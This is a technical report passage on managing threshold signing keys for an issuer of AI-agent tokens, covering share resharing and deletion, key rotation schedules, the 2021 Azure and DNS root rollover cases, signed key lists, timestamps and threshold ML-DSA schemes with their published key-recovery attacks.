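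In drand, a group file lists the members, the threshold, the public key and when the group takes over. The servers compare a hash of the file to check that they are resharing from the same group. In *Seamless Reconfiguration for DAG BFT (Technical Report)*, Hu, Jehl and colleagues (2026) number their groups, and each group follows directly from the one before. They leave the choice of members to a trusted party, or to Byzantine agreement among the current members.

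The usual way to switch to a new group of servers is to put the change in the same sequence as all other requests. If a PBFT issuer makes the change request number 60, the old group handles requests up to 60 and the new group handles those from 61 onwards. The new servers need the old group's budget and revocation records before they start.

The servers also have to decide when to delete their old shares. Suppose servers 1 and 2 of a 3-of-4 issuer finish a refresh and delete theirs, but servers 3 and 4 never received the new values. Two new shares and two old ones cannot make a signature, so the key is lost unless servers 3 and 4 can still get the missing values.

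*PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) describes a safer order for a related service that computes a secret function instead of signatures. A leader proposes a signed record of the new sharing, and the other servers check it, confirm it and then commit to it. The servers keep using their old shares until they hold enough commit messages, and delete the old shares only after switching to the new ones. Every request specifies one record, so old and new shares never mix.

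In that protocol, "enough" means as many messages as the key's threshold. This rule relies on a broadcast channel that gives every honest server the same announcements. Without one, an issuer should wait for a full quorum, because with a threshold of f + 1, a corrupted server could help two different records each collect enough messages.

### Old shares that still work

Refreshing does not cancel the old shares. In the toy example, 2, 16 and 2 still combine to 11, and verifiers still accept signatures made with that key. Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* gives the example of a 2-of-3 group in which Alice and Bob refresh their shares, remove Eve and add Carol. Eve's old share is useless if Alice and Bob both delete theirs, but if Bob keeps his, he and Eve can sign together, and neither Alice nor Carol can stop them.

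The statement in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* that old shares become useless is therefore true only if fewer than k shares from the same period survive. After every refresh, at least n − k + 1 servers must delete their old shares, or two servers in a 3-of-4 issuer and three in a 2-of-4 issuer. Five years of weekly refreshes leave about 260 old sets, and any set with k surviving shares is enough to forge tokens.

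A server cannot prove that it has erased its share. It can sign a statement saying so, but a copy may remain in a backup or a virtual machine snapshot. Sharma and Srivastava assume secure erasure in their security proof. Hu and colleagues assume that no group ever has more than f corrupted members, even after another group has replaced it. For an issuer, that assumption would also apply to a retired server sold with its disk unwiped.

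Operators can reduce the risk by keeping key shares out of backups, since the other servers can restore a lost share. This matters most if one backup service covers all the servers, because that service could then hold every server's share.

Deployed systems routinely replace members under a fixed public key. Internet Computer's *Subnet Keys and Subnet Signatures* describes a blockchain network divided into groups of machines called subnets, which each sign with threshold BLS. When a subnet's membership changes, the machines reshare its key using a protocol that tolerates unlimited message delays and faults in up to a third of them. drand's users also keep the same public key through every change of members, but drand relies on timeouts, so it may exclude an honest server whose messages arrive late.

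The drand specification states that old shares are not valid within the new group, but it does not include a step for deleting them. If enough former members kept their shares, they could combine them in private. BLS signatures are unique, so theirs would be identical to the new group's, and they could compute future random numbers before anyone else. Former members of a token issuer could forge tokens the same way, and the tokens would not show which group had signed them.

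A refresh is enough after a break-in at one server of a 3-of-4 issuer if the operator removes the intruder and at most one other share from the same period could have leaked. The issuer needs a new public key if unauthorised people may hold three shares from any one period. This could happen if an intruder exploited a flaw in software that all the servers ran, or if someone stole a backup containing three shares. A company that buys an issuer from another firm also needs a new public key, because the seller's staff had access to every old server.

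If operators cannot tell from the logs how many shares leaked, replacing the key is safer, although every verifier then needs the new public key. Replacing the key on a schedule, even without a known leak, limits how long a forgotten share can be misused.

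## Changing the signing key while old tokens stay verifiable

Key rotation replaces the signing key itself, so every verifier needs a new public key. If the supplier's ordering service receives a token signed with the new key before it has the matching public key, it rejects a valid order. If it removes the old public key too soon, it rejects tokens that the issuer signed minutes earlier. Both public keys therefore have to be available for a period that depends on how long verifiers keep copies of keys and how long tokens last.

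### How verifiers find the right key

An issuer usually publishes its public keys as a list at a fixed web address. For JWTs, this list is a JSON Web Key Set. Each key in the set has an identifier, and tokens signed with that key carry the identifier in their kid field, such as "2026-b" in the token for printer parts. The verifier downloads the list and caches it.

Anyone can write any key identifier in a token, so the verifier may use the identifier only to choose among keys it already trusts. The verifier must also take the key list's address from its own settings, because a forger could put the address of a list of their own keys in the token.

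A verifier that receives a token with an unfamiliar key identifier downloads the issuer's key list again, in case the issuer has added a key. Attackers could trigger repeated downloads by sending tokens with invented identifiers. Microsoft therefore advises applications that accept its login tokens to check the list every 24 hours, and to download it again after a token fails validation at most once every five minutes. Microsoft's list always contains more than one valid key, and applications must be ready to use any of them.

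A verifier that limits how often it downloads a signer's list of public keys can reject the first tokens from a new key. A large service, for example, may not download a list that it fetched less than 60 seconds ago. The web login standard OpenID Connect currently lets a signer start using a new key at any time. *Key rotation should require a delay between publishing a key*, a proposal to amend the standard, would require signers to wait between publishing a key and using it. Microsoft's *Rotate signing keys* similarly advises organisations that issue digital credentials with their own keys to wait until the updated public document is online before signing with a new key.

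### The schedule for a routine change

Let C be the maximum age at which a verifier still uses its cached list of public keys, L the maximum token lifetime, and ε the maximum clock error. The issuer publishes the new public key at time t₀ and starts signing with the new key at t₁. It last signs with the old key at t₂ and removes the old public key from the list at t₃.

A verifier that downloaded the list just before t₀ may rely on that copy until t₀ + C, so

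t₁ ≥ t₀ + C.

The last token from the old key expires at t₂ + L, and a verifier with a slow clock accepts it for up to ε longer, so

t₃ ≥ t₂ + L + ε.

The online retailer Zalando uses the second rule, according to sysdesign-wiki's *JSON Web Keys (JWK)* (2025). After a key is retired, Zalando's automated system waits for the longest token lifetime plus a safety buffer, then drops the key.

Suppose verifiers keep the list for up to 24 hours, clocks are wrong by at most a minute, and the issuer switches keys at a single moment.

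| Step | One-hour tokens | 30-day delegations |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the new public key | 1 June, 09:00 | 1 June, 09:00 |
| Switch to signing with the new key | 2 June, 09:00 | 2 June, 09:00 |
| Last token from the old key expires | 2 June, 10:00 | 2 July, 09:00 |
| Remove the old public key | 2 June, 10:01 | 2 July, 09:01 |

An agent with a 30-day delegation can sign child tokens for other agents throughout June. These child tokens do not extend the schedule, because they cannot outlive their parent token.

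The issuer does not need the old private key after 09:00 on 2 June, even if delegations last 30 days, so the signing servers can delete their shares of it then.

Long-lived tokens make the list longer. If the issuer changes its key every week and signs 30-day delegations, each public key stays on the list for 1 + 7 + 30 = 38 days, so the list holds five or six keys. An agent could instead present its 30-day delegation only to the issuer, which would exchange it for one-hour tokens. Suppliers would then need the old key for only an hour, but the agent could not keep working during a long issuer outage.

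Auth0, a company that runs login services, always includes the next key in its published list, so verifiers normally have it well before the switch. Auth0's *Tenant Signing Key Rotation* recommends waiting at least 24 hours after the switch before revoking the previous key. A 24-hour wait is ample for one-hour tokens but much too short for 30-day delegations.

Changing keys on a schedule doesn't help a verifier if its programmer hard-coded one public key and never arranged to update it. Microsoft lets administrators find such applications before a key change by assigning a different signing key to one application and then trying to log in to it.

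### Schedules in designs for AI agents

Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, proposes that each organisation that vouches for agents publish a key file that lists start and end dates for every key. Verifiers cache the keys and download the file again when a signature check fails. The paper's example key is valid from 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2027.

An operator who publishes an end date for a signing key must decide what that date means. If verifiers reject the key from an end date of 1 January 2027, the issuer must sign its last 30-day delegation by 2 December 2026. If the issuer only stops signing on that date, verifiers must keep accepting the key until 31 January.

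A key change also affects verifiers run by other organisations. In the *Agent Control Protocol*, for example, one bank can check another bank's agent using only that bank's published public key. A fixed overlap between old and new keys is easy to announce to outside partners, but it has to be longer than the longest token life. With a seven-day overlap, a 30-day delegation signed just before the switch would stop working 23 days early.

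Zhu and Wang allow no overlap when a self-modifying agent replaces itself with a new version, because a crash during the change could leave both versions able to act. Their single-step ledger passed all 16 tests that simulated such a crash. They need no overlap because every protected action goes through a gateway that checks the current records. A supplier that verifies tokens offline cannot check those records, so it needs both the old and new keys for a time.

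### The Azure outage of March 2021

Azure Active Directory was the login service for Microsoft's cloud products and many other companies' applications. In March 2021, a key that was still in use disappeared from its list of public keys. In *Notification*, Turscak (2021) posted Microsoft's preliminary account of the outage that followed.

An automated system removed unused keys on a schedule. Staff had marked one key "retain" for longer than usual because a complex migration between clouds still needed it, but a bug made the system ignore the mark and remove the key. The public list of keys changed at 19:00 UTC on 15 March. As applications downloaded the new list, they stopped accepting tokens signed with the removed key, and people lost access to services including Teams and Exchange.

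Engineers restored the list at 21:05, after the faulty version had been online for about two hours, but applications that had cached it continued to reject valid tokens. Recovery times varied because each application handled its cache differently. Some storage services recovered only after Microsoft forced them to discard their copies. Microsoft declared the outage over at 09:25 the next morning, about twelve hours after the list was restored.

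Microsoft was already introducing a backup login system that could issue tokens during an outage, but it did not help because applications still had to check those tokens against the faulty list. An issuer with seven signing servers would have had the same problem, since the threshold protects only signing.

Microsoft had also finished new safeguards for adding keys, but those for removing keys were not due until the middle of the year. A threshold issuer could require three of its four signing servers to approve each routine removal. Each server would record the latest expiry time among the tokens it had helped sign with the old key, and refuse to approve the key's removal until then. Any two groups of three share an honest server, so every group of three would include at least one server that blocked a premature removal.

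Operators may respond to such outages by changing keys less often, but a stolen key then stays usable for longer. The attackers in the Storm-0558 intrusion used a seven-year-old Microsoft key.

### The DNS root key

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Its security extensions, DNSSEC, add signatures to the answers. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, check these signatures through a chain of keys that starts with a single root key. Each resolver stores the root public key in advance, because there is no higher key to sign it.

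A presentation hosted by DNS-OARC, an organisation for DNS operators, describes how to change this key. The operator first publishes the new key in a set signed with the current key. Later, the operator starts signing with the new key but keeps the old one in the set. The operator then marks the old key as revoked, and finally removes it.

Resolvers that follow the automatic procedure trust the new key only after they have seen it for 30 days. If they trusted it immediately, a thief with the current key could sign a key set that included their own key, and resolvers would accept it within minutes. The wait gives the operator time to notice and respond.

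ICANN, which coordinates the DNS, planned the first change of the root key for 2017 but delayed it until October 2018 because early data suggested that too many resolvers lacked the new key (Wessels and Arends, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). The second change followed a much longer schedule, which appears in *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* by IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root key.

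| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | The new key appears in the published set |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that follow the automatic procedure should trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing and the old one stops |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
| 22 March 2027 | Planned removal of the old key |

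Before the switch, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send data about their keys had the new key. This figure doesn't measure the share of users who were ready, because some resolvers serve one office while others serve millions of people, and many send no data.

The switch took place on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. Four days later ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems, and said it would continue monitoring.

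The new key was public for 21 months before its first use. IANA plans to change the key about every three years and to publish each successor about two years ahead. Publishing early gives slow resolvers time to adopt the new key and provides a standby that IANA could use sooner in an emergency.

Advance notice does not help if the new signatures are wrong. On 5 May 2026 DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, started publishing incorrect signatures during a routine, scheduled key change. sysdesign-wiki's *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (2026), a summary of an account by the internet company Cloudflare, explains that resolvers that check signatures had to return errors, which could have made millions of domains unreachable. A token issuer can catch such a mistake by signing a test token and checking it with an ordinary verifier that has downloaded the public list. A check that uses only the coordinator's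 own copy of the key will miss an error in the published copy.

### Who signs the key list

Web applications usually trust a key list because it arrives over an encrypted connection from the right address. An intruder who controls the web server at that address can add a key and sign any token with it. Verifiers would accept these tokens even if all the issuer's signing servers were honest, so splitting the issuer's key would give little protection.

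A group of administrators can close this gap by signing the list with their own keys, which they keep offline. Verifiers then need to know who belongs to the group, and its members will change. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, handles this without a master key above the group. Its root file names the group's keys and the number of signatures required. Client programs come with one version of this file and accept the next version only if a threshold of the old keys and a threshold of the new keys have both signed it.

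The signatures from the old keys prove that the existing group approved the change, and the signatures from the new keys prove that enough members of the new group have working keys. Without the new keys' signatures, a copying error in the new file could leave nobody able to sign the version after it.

Suppose administrators A, B, C, D and E manage the list, and any three can sign. If F replaces E, signatures from A, B and C meet the thresholds of both the old and new groups. If F, G and H instead replace A, B and C, signatures from D and E count towards both thresholds, but the operator also needs one from A, B or C and one from F, G or H, for a total of four.

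A client that has been offline for years downloads each missing version of the file in order and checks it against the one before, so the operator must keep every version online. The file also has an expiry date. If the newest version a client can find has expired, the client stops accepting updates, because an attacker on the network might be hiding a newer one.

A token issuer can use this arrangement for its public keys. An intruder on the web server could then withhold a new list but not alter it, and a thief with the issuer's signing key could not add another key. The DNS root has less protection against such a thief, because the key in daily use is also used to introduce its successor. With this arrangement, however, a thief who obtains three of the five administrators' keys can sign a new root file that verifiers cannot distinguish from a genuine one. The operator would then have to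 replace the file on every verifier by another route, such as a software update protected by a different key.

### Verifiers and servers that miss the change

A partition can prevent a verifier from downloading the new key in time. Suppose the supplier's ordering service normally downloads the list every 24 hours but will use an old copy for up to seven days if downloads fail. C in the schedule is then seven days, so the issuer has to publish a new key at least seven days before using it. If the service used old copies indefinitely, no advance notice would be long enough, and the service might never learn that the operator had withdrawn a stolen key. The service should therefore fail closed once its copy is seven days old.

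An agent that can reach both sides could bring the latest list to the supplier along with its token. If the administrators have signed the list, the supplier does not need to trust whoever delivers it. The supplier must still check the list's version number and expiry date, or a hijacked agent could deliver an old list that includes a stolen key.

The automatic procedure for the DNS root is stricter. A resolver that was switched off in 2024 and reconnected on 20 September 2026 had to observe the new key for 30 days, until 20 October, before trusting it. The old key stopped signing on 11 October, so from then on the resolver could no longer verify the set of root keys. Its operator has to install the new key through a software update or from the signed file that IANA distributes.

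Signing servers can miss the change too. Suppose server 4 of a 3-of-4 issuer is disconnected while the other three create the new key. Those three can sign with the new key as long as they are all working. When server 4 returns, they can give it a share by the same method that restores a lost share.

If each server switched keys according to its own clock, the servers could split two against two, as they could during a policy update. The coordinator should therefore specify the key in each token it proposes, and servers should accept either key for a few minutes around the switch. They also need a single record of grants that covers both keys, or they might grant the last $500 twice, once under each key.

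The wait before removing the old public key starts when the servers can no longer sign with the old private key, which may be later than planned. In the one-hour example, a token signed with the old key at 09:30 is valid until 10:30, but verifiers may drop the public key from 10:01. The operator can wait for three of the four servers to confirm that they have deleted their old shares. Even if one of the three is lying, it and the fourth server have only two shares between them, which is too few to sign.

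### Replacing a stolen key

After a key is stolen, the operator has to take it off the list before the honest tokens expire, because verifiers would otherwise accept the thief's tokens too. Accepting only tokens dated before the theft would not prevent this, because the signer writes the date, and a thief who takes the key in September can sign a token dated June.

The longer tokens last, the longer a thief can use backdated ones. Suppose the issuer retires a key at 09:00 on 2 June and someone steals it afterwards. If verifiers know the retirement time and refuse tokens that last more than an hour, every backdated token will have expired by 10:00. If they allow 30-day delegations, the thief can use forged ones until 2 July. If the issuer is still using the key when it discovers the theft, verifiers have to reject every token signed with that key, including the legitimate ones.

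For short-lived tokens, the disruption is brief if the issuer has another key ready. A service as fast as Shaw's could answer 1,000 simultaneous requests for new tokens in about 17 seconds. Replacing 30-day delegations is harder, because people may have approved them individually. The issuer can sign new copies of the delegations in its records, provided the intruder has not altered those records. The issuer can also publish a list of the hashes of genuine delegations, signed with the new key, for agents that cannot contact it. The hashes of 10,000 delegations would take up about 320 kilobytes.

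Verifiers reject tokens signed with a stolen key only after they have downloaded the new key list. If they cache the list for 24 hours, the thief may have another day to forge tokens. Microsoft and Rodriguez both provide for downloading the list after a failed check, but this does not shorten the period, because forged tokens pass the check while the stolen key is in the cache.

When a verifier receives a legitimate token signed with a key it doesn't have, it downloads the issuer's key list. If it replaces its whole list with the download, it also removes the stolen key. If the issuer instead switches to a standby key that verifiers already have, new tokens work immediately but don't trigger a download. The issuer then needs a way to tell verifiers directly to drop the stolen key.

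The standby key is useful only if the intruder did not steal it too. If the operator kept the standby shares on the signing servers, an intruder who copied three shares of the current key from those servers would have found the standby shares there as well. Storing them offline is safer, but fetching them in an emergency takes time.

### Proving when a token was signed

A timestamp from a service outside the issuer can show that a token existed before the signing key was stolen. The service receives a hash of the token, adds the current time and signs both with its own key. If the issuer gets a timestamp for each 30-day delegation immediately after signing it, verifiers can continue to accept delegations timestamped before the theft.

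The timestamped hash must cover the issuer's signature as well as the token's text. Otherwise, someone could get a timestamp in June for an unsigned token that permits spending $50,000, then have whoever stole the signing key sign it in September.

A thief who also steals the timestamp service's key can backdate tokens again. The service can split its key across several servers, or the issuer can get timestamps from two separate organisations.

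A public log reduces the need to trust one service. The operator adds new entries at the end and never changes old ones. A program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. The operator publishes this hash regularly, and outsiders keep dated copies.

To prove that a token is in the log, its holder supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of pairing. For a log of a million tokens, this takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The verifier recalculates the final hash from them and compares it with the published one. Inserting a token into the June log in September would change the final hash, so outsiders who still have the hash from June would be able to detect it.

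Timestamps and logs both require a cut-off date, and choosing it may be the hardest part. If the thief signed a token in August and logged it the same day, its August date is genuine. The cut-off must therefore be the earliest time the thief could have had the key, which may be long before anyone noticed the theft. If an insider took the Storm-0558 key when it was created, timestamps could not have shown that any token signed with it was legitimate.

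### Records checked years later

Suppose an auditor in 2031 wants to check whether the purchasing agent had permission to buy printer parts in 2026. The token expired long ago, but the auditor only needs to show that it was valid at 14:05 on the day of the order. That requires the token, the public key "2026-b", and evidence that the key belonged to the issuer that day.

The issuer will have removed that key from its public list years earlier, so the company should archive every version of the list with the administrators' signatures, and never give two keys the same identifier. It also needs to keep its revocation records, because a token with a valid signature may have belonged to an agent that an administrator had already stopped.

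A thief who in 2029 finds enough old key shares in a forgotten backup can forge permissions dated 2026. Genuine records timestamped in 2026 remain good evidence, because the thief cannot obtain a 2026 timestamp in 2029. For records without timestamps, the auditor has to rely on other evidence, such as the supplier's invoices and bank statements.

The *Agent Control Protocol* keeps a signed record of each admission decision, which other organisations can check with the institution's public key. If one key signed both tokens and records, stealing it would undermine trust in both, so an operator should use separate keys or get outside timestamps for the records.

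Shaw's service links its records by hashes, but someone who controls the database can still alter a record from 2026 and recalculate every later hash. To make such changes detectable, the company can send the latest hash to an outside party each day, which adds up to less than 12 kilobytes a year. The auditor then recalculates the chain and compares it with the hashes the outside party received. This would reveal a change to any record made before the last hash was sent.

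Timestamps need renewal too. Suppose a record has a timestamp from 2026, and in 2030 the archive gets a second one, under a different key, that covers both the record and the first timestamp. If someone steals the 2026 timestamp key in 2032, the second timestamp still proves that the first existed before the theft. One new timestamp can cover a million records if the archive combines their hashes as a public log does. The archive must also renew its timestamps before advances in computing make the old signature algorithm unsafe, because a later timestamp cannot show that the older signatures are genuine.

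## Threshold signatures that resist quantum computers

On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said in a joint statement, quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), that the weaknesses did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

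Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. A presidential order in June had set dates of 2030 and 2031 for federal agencies' high-value systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

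The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that the NSA did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries either. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, attended a briefing and advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Other experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Operators who sign tokens with Ed25519 therefore have to plan without knowing whether the discoveries affect it.

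### Why splitting the key does not help

RSA is secure only while nobody can factor large numbers. ECDSA, BLS and the Ed25519 signatures that FROST produces are secure only while nobody can compute x from g^x. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so *LaTSEC* (Arzaki, Esgin and colleagues, 2026) classifies the threshold versions of all these schemes as vulnerable. Splitting the private key among more servers doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker can compute the key from the public key without stealing any shares.

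Protecting tokens from quantum computers is less urgent in one respect than protecting encrypted messages. An eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them years later, whereas a ten-minute token is useless after it expires. But the issuer and all its verifiers must change algorithms before anyone can carry out an attack, and updating verifiers at many companies can take years.

### Why ML-DSA is hard to split

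The main replacement is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised as FIPS 204. It relies on lattice problems, which involve finding small solutions to large systems of equations. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found lie in different mathematics and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices.

In the middle-strength version, ML-DSA-65, the private key consists of two lists of numbers between −4 and 4, called s₁ and s₂. The public key contains a matrix A and the leading digits of t = A·s₁ + s₂. Signing resembles a Schnorr signature. The signer picks a random list y, computes w = A·y, rounds it to get w₁, and hashes w₁ with the message to get the challenge c. The main part of the signature is

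z = y + c·s₁.

A Schnorr nonce can be any number modulo p, so it hides the key completely. In ML-DSA, the entries of z must be small, because otherwise anyone could forge a signature. The entries of y therefore have to come from a limited range. Suppose an entry of y lies between −10 and 10, and the key shifts it by at most 2 in either direction. An observer who sees z = 12 knows that the shift was 2. To prevent this, the signer discards every z outside the range from −8 to 8. Inside that range, all values are equally likely whatever the shift was, so z reveals nothing about the shift. In ML-DSA-65, the entries of y go up to about 524,000 and the shift is at most 196.

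A second check protects s₂. The verifier does not know w and can compute only

A·z − c·t = w − c·s₂,

apart from a small correction for the missing digits of t. The signature works only if this rounds to the same w₁. The signer discards the attempt if any entry of w − c·s₂ is within 196 of a rounding boundary, which also stops signatures from leaking s₂. A single signer needs four or five attempts on average, and nobody sees the failed ones.

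Several servers have to answer the same yes-or-no question about w − c·s₂ without any of them learning y or s₂. They cannot publish w, because anyone could solve w = A·y for y and then get s₁ from z. They also cannot round their own parts and add the results. If two servers hold 17 and 15 and round down to tens, their rounded values add up to 20, but the true sum, 32, rounds down to 30. The missing carry depends on the digits that the servers must keep secret.

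### Threshold versions of ML-DSA

One solution is secure multiparty computation, in which servers calculate with numbers split into secret shares and reveal only the result. This takes many rounds of messages. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) reports that a scheme called Quorus needs 16 to 29 rounds. At 40 milliseconds per round, 16 rounds take 640 milliseconds.

Kao's earlier scheme, in *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG*, reduces the number of rounds. The servers jointly create y in the same way as the key, as a polynomial of which each server holds one value. Each server replies with yᵢ + c·sᵢ, where sᵢ is its share of s₁, and the usual Lagrange weights turn these replies into y + c·s₁. The scheme comes in three versions, which differ in who runs the check on s₂:

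- A coordinator inside secure hardware runs it, and a 3-of-5 signature takes 5.8 milliseconds.
- All the signing servers run it by multiparty computation, which takes 21.5 milliseconds.
- Two designated machines, at least one of which must be honest, run it between them in 22.1 milliseconds. The signers can prepare their random values in advance and reply within a set time, such as five minutes, so this version suits people who approve requests by hand.

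These times include three to four attempts on average but evidently exclude long-distance network delays. If each message takes 40 milliseconds, five rounds through a coordinator take 400 milliseconds, and three attempts in a row take 1.2 seconds. The scheme also needs a trusted dealer to create the key.

*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) avoids the joint check by giving the servers short key shares. For a 3-of-4 issuer, the key can be the sum of six short pieces, one for each pair of servers. Each piece goes to the two servers outside its pair, so any two servers lack one piece and any three have them all. *Mithril* (Niot, 2026) explains that each server can run the discard check on its own reply because the pieces are short. The number of pieces grows quickly with the size of the group, and in a 16-of-32 group each server would hold about 300 million. The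 scheme supports up to six servers, which is enough for 3-of-4 or 3-of-5 but not for 5-of-7, with at most 1 MB of traffic per server on average.

In TALUS, Kao and Chang replace the check on s₂ with a careful choice of y. If every entry of w is more than 196 from a rounding boundary, no possible value of c·s₂ can push it across. This depends only on A and y, so the servers can look for suitable values of y before any request arrives. A single entry is safe with probability 1 − 196/261,888, and w has 1,536 entries, so the share of usable values is

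(1 − 196/261,888)^1,536 ≈ 31.7%.

The servers need about three trials to find one. In tests of the secure-hardware version, 99.6% of first signing attempts then succeeded. With three signers, computing time on one machine, including preparation, was about 1.5 milliseconds per signature with secure hardware and 4.1 milliseconds without it.

Ordinary ML-DSA verifiers accept signatures from every scheme in the table. The round counts for Mithril (Celi and colleagues' scheme) and Quorus come from Kao and Chang.

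| Scheme | Condition for security | Rounds when signing |
|---|---|---|
| Kao's scheme, secure hardware | The hardware keeps its secrets | 3 per attempt |
| Kao's scheme, all servers | Two honest servers in each signing group | 5 per attempt |
| Kao's scheme, two machines | One of the two is honest | 2 per attempt |
| Mithril | Fewer corrupted servers than the threshold | 3 per attempt |
| Quorus | An honest majority | 16 to 29 |
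| TALUS, secure hardware | The hardware keeps its secrets | 1 per attempt |
| TALUS, all servers | An honest majority | 2 per attempt |

The versions that use secure hardware bring back much of the risk that splitting the key was meant to remove. In TALUS the hardware holds y, so an intruder who reads its memory during a single signature can compute s₁.

Without secure hardware, TALUS needs at least 2k − 1 servers to prepare the random values, which rules out a 3-of-4 issuer. A 3-of-5 issuer needs all five servers for the preparation, although any three can sign later. Each value works for only one group of three, so the operator needs a stock of values for each of the ten possible groups to keep signing no matter which two servers are down.

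### The limits of TALUS

Each TALUS signature leaks a little information about s₂. Kao and Chang therefore limit an ML-DSA-65 key to about 16,000 signatures, after which the issuer must switch to a new public key. Refreshing the shares does not help, because the signatures leak information about the key itself. An issuer that renews ten-minute tokens for 1,000 agents signs 3.3 tokens a second and would use up a key in about 82 minutes. If verifiers cache the key list for 24 hours, the issuer would have to publish about 18 keys in advance.

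Kao and Chang recommend TALUS for rare and valuable signatures, such as those made with a certificate authority's root key. TALUS could also suit a key that signs an issuer's list of public keys once a week. The servers also need a shared count of signing attempts, because attempts by all groups count towards the same limit.

The evidence for the limit is incomplete. Kao and Chang estimate that the best attack they know takes about 2^160 steps at that point, but they can prove only that it takes at least 2^58, which large computing clusters could carry out.

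Earlier versions of TALUS had worse problems. *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, July 2026) showed that anyone who saw the messages from key generation could compute the key. The servers published the matrix A multiplied by their key shares, much as FROST servers publish g^sᵢ. In ML-DSA, A has at least as many rows as columns, so recovering the shares takes only ordinary linear algebra.

*A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, August 2026) describes a way to make honest servers reuse a random value, y. Suppose an intruder controls the coordinator and servers 1 and 2 of a 3-of-5 issuer. The coordinator asks server 3 to help sign one message and server 4 to help sign another, using the same y for both. Each honest server uses its share of y only once, but the intruder gets both y + c·s₁ and y + c′·s₁. Together these reveal s₁, as with a reused Schnorr nonce. The revised TALUS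 ties each y to a single group of servers, but after two such attacks in two months, it seems too early to use TALUS to protect payments.

Kao and Chang also found a limit on signatures per key that affects other schemes. When y is a sum of random numbers from several servers, middle values are more common than extreme ones, just as two dice add up to 7 more often than to 12. The key shifts this pattern slightly, and anyone who collects about a billion ML-DSA-65 signatures under one key can measure the shift and recover the key. The limit appears to apply to Kao's earlier scheme, where y is also a sum. An issuer signing 3.3 tokens a second would take about ten years to reach a billion, so changing the key every year would keep it well below the limit.

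The security proof for the earlier scheme covers far fewer signatures. In groups of up to 17 servers, it allows for a loss of up to 0.007 bits of security per signature. After about 27,000 signatures, the total loss could exceed the 192 bits that ML-DSA-65 is designed to provide, so the proof no longer rules out an attack, although no known attack works that early.

### Finding the server that spoiled a signature

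FROST's test for bad partial signatures does not carry over to ML-DSA, because the servers would have to publish A·yᵢ and A·sᵢ, which Niot's attack exploits. The revised TALUS can trace a fault in the preparation to the server responsible, but it cannot yet identify which server sent a bad reply during signing.

The coordinator detects that the combined signature is invalid and can try another group. If one of the five servers is corrupted, six of the ten possible groups of three include it, so the coordinator needs at most seven attempts. But every attempt counts towards the limit of 16,000, so a corrupted server can also use up the key faster.

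Some lattice schemes outside the ML-DSA standard can identify the culprit. In LaTSEC, each server has a short share sᵢ and a public key tᵢ = A·sᵢ, which Arzaki and colleagues prove is safe to publish. The server first commits to wᵢ = A·rᵢ for a fresh random rᵢ and later replies with zᵢ = c·sᵢ + rᵢ. The coordinator checks that zᵢ is short and that

A·zᵢ − c·tᵢ = wᵢ.

This takes 1.3 milliseconds per reply and requires no extra messages. The drawbacks are that the signature is 43.6 kB and ordinary ML-DSA verifiers reject it. With 60 servers, LaTSEC also tolerates only six corrupted servers and needs 46 to sign.

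Arzaki and colleagues list other schemes that make different compromises. In Olingo, each server attaches a proof that it followed the protocol. Signatures are 11.3 kB, but each server sends 852 kB per signature. TRaccoon-IA uses an additional protocol to look for the server at fault, but only after a failure. Its signatures are 12.7 kB.

### How large the tokens become

An ML-DSA-65 signature takes 3,309 bytes. Almost all of that is z, which has 1,280 entries of 20 bits each, or 3,200 bytes. A JWT stores the signature as text, which makes it a third longer.

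| Signatures on a token | Bytes | Characters of text |
|---|---|---|
| One Ed25519 | 64 | 86 |
| Three Ed25519 | 192 | 258 |
| One ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 4,412 |
| One Ed25519 and one ML-DSA-65 | 3,373 | 4,498 |
| Three ML-DSA-65 | 9,927 | 13,236 |

Agents usually send a token in the header of a web request. Some common web servers reject a header line longer than about 8,000 characters unless the operator raises the limit. A token with one ML-DSA-65 signature fits, but one with three does not. Delegation chains reach the same limit even if the issuer's key is split, because each agent in the chain adds its own signature. The agent can send a long chain in the body of the request, or exchange it at the issuer for a single token. Including only a 32-byte fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token also saves space, since the full key takes 1,952 bytes.

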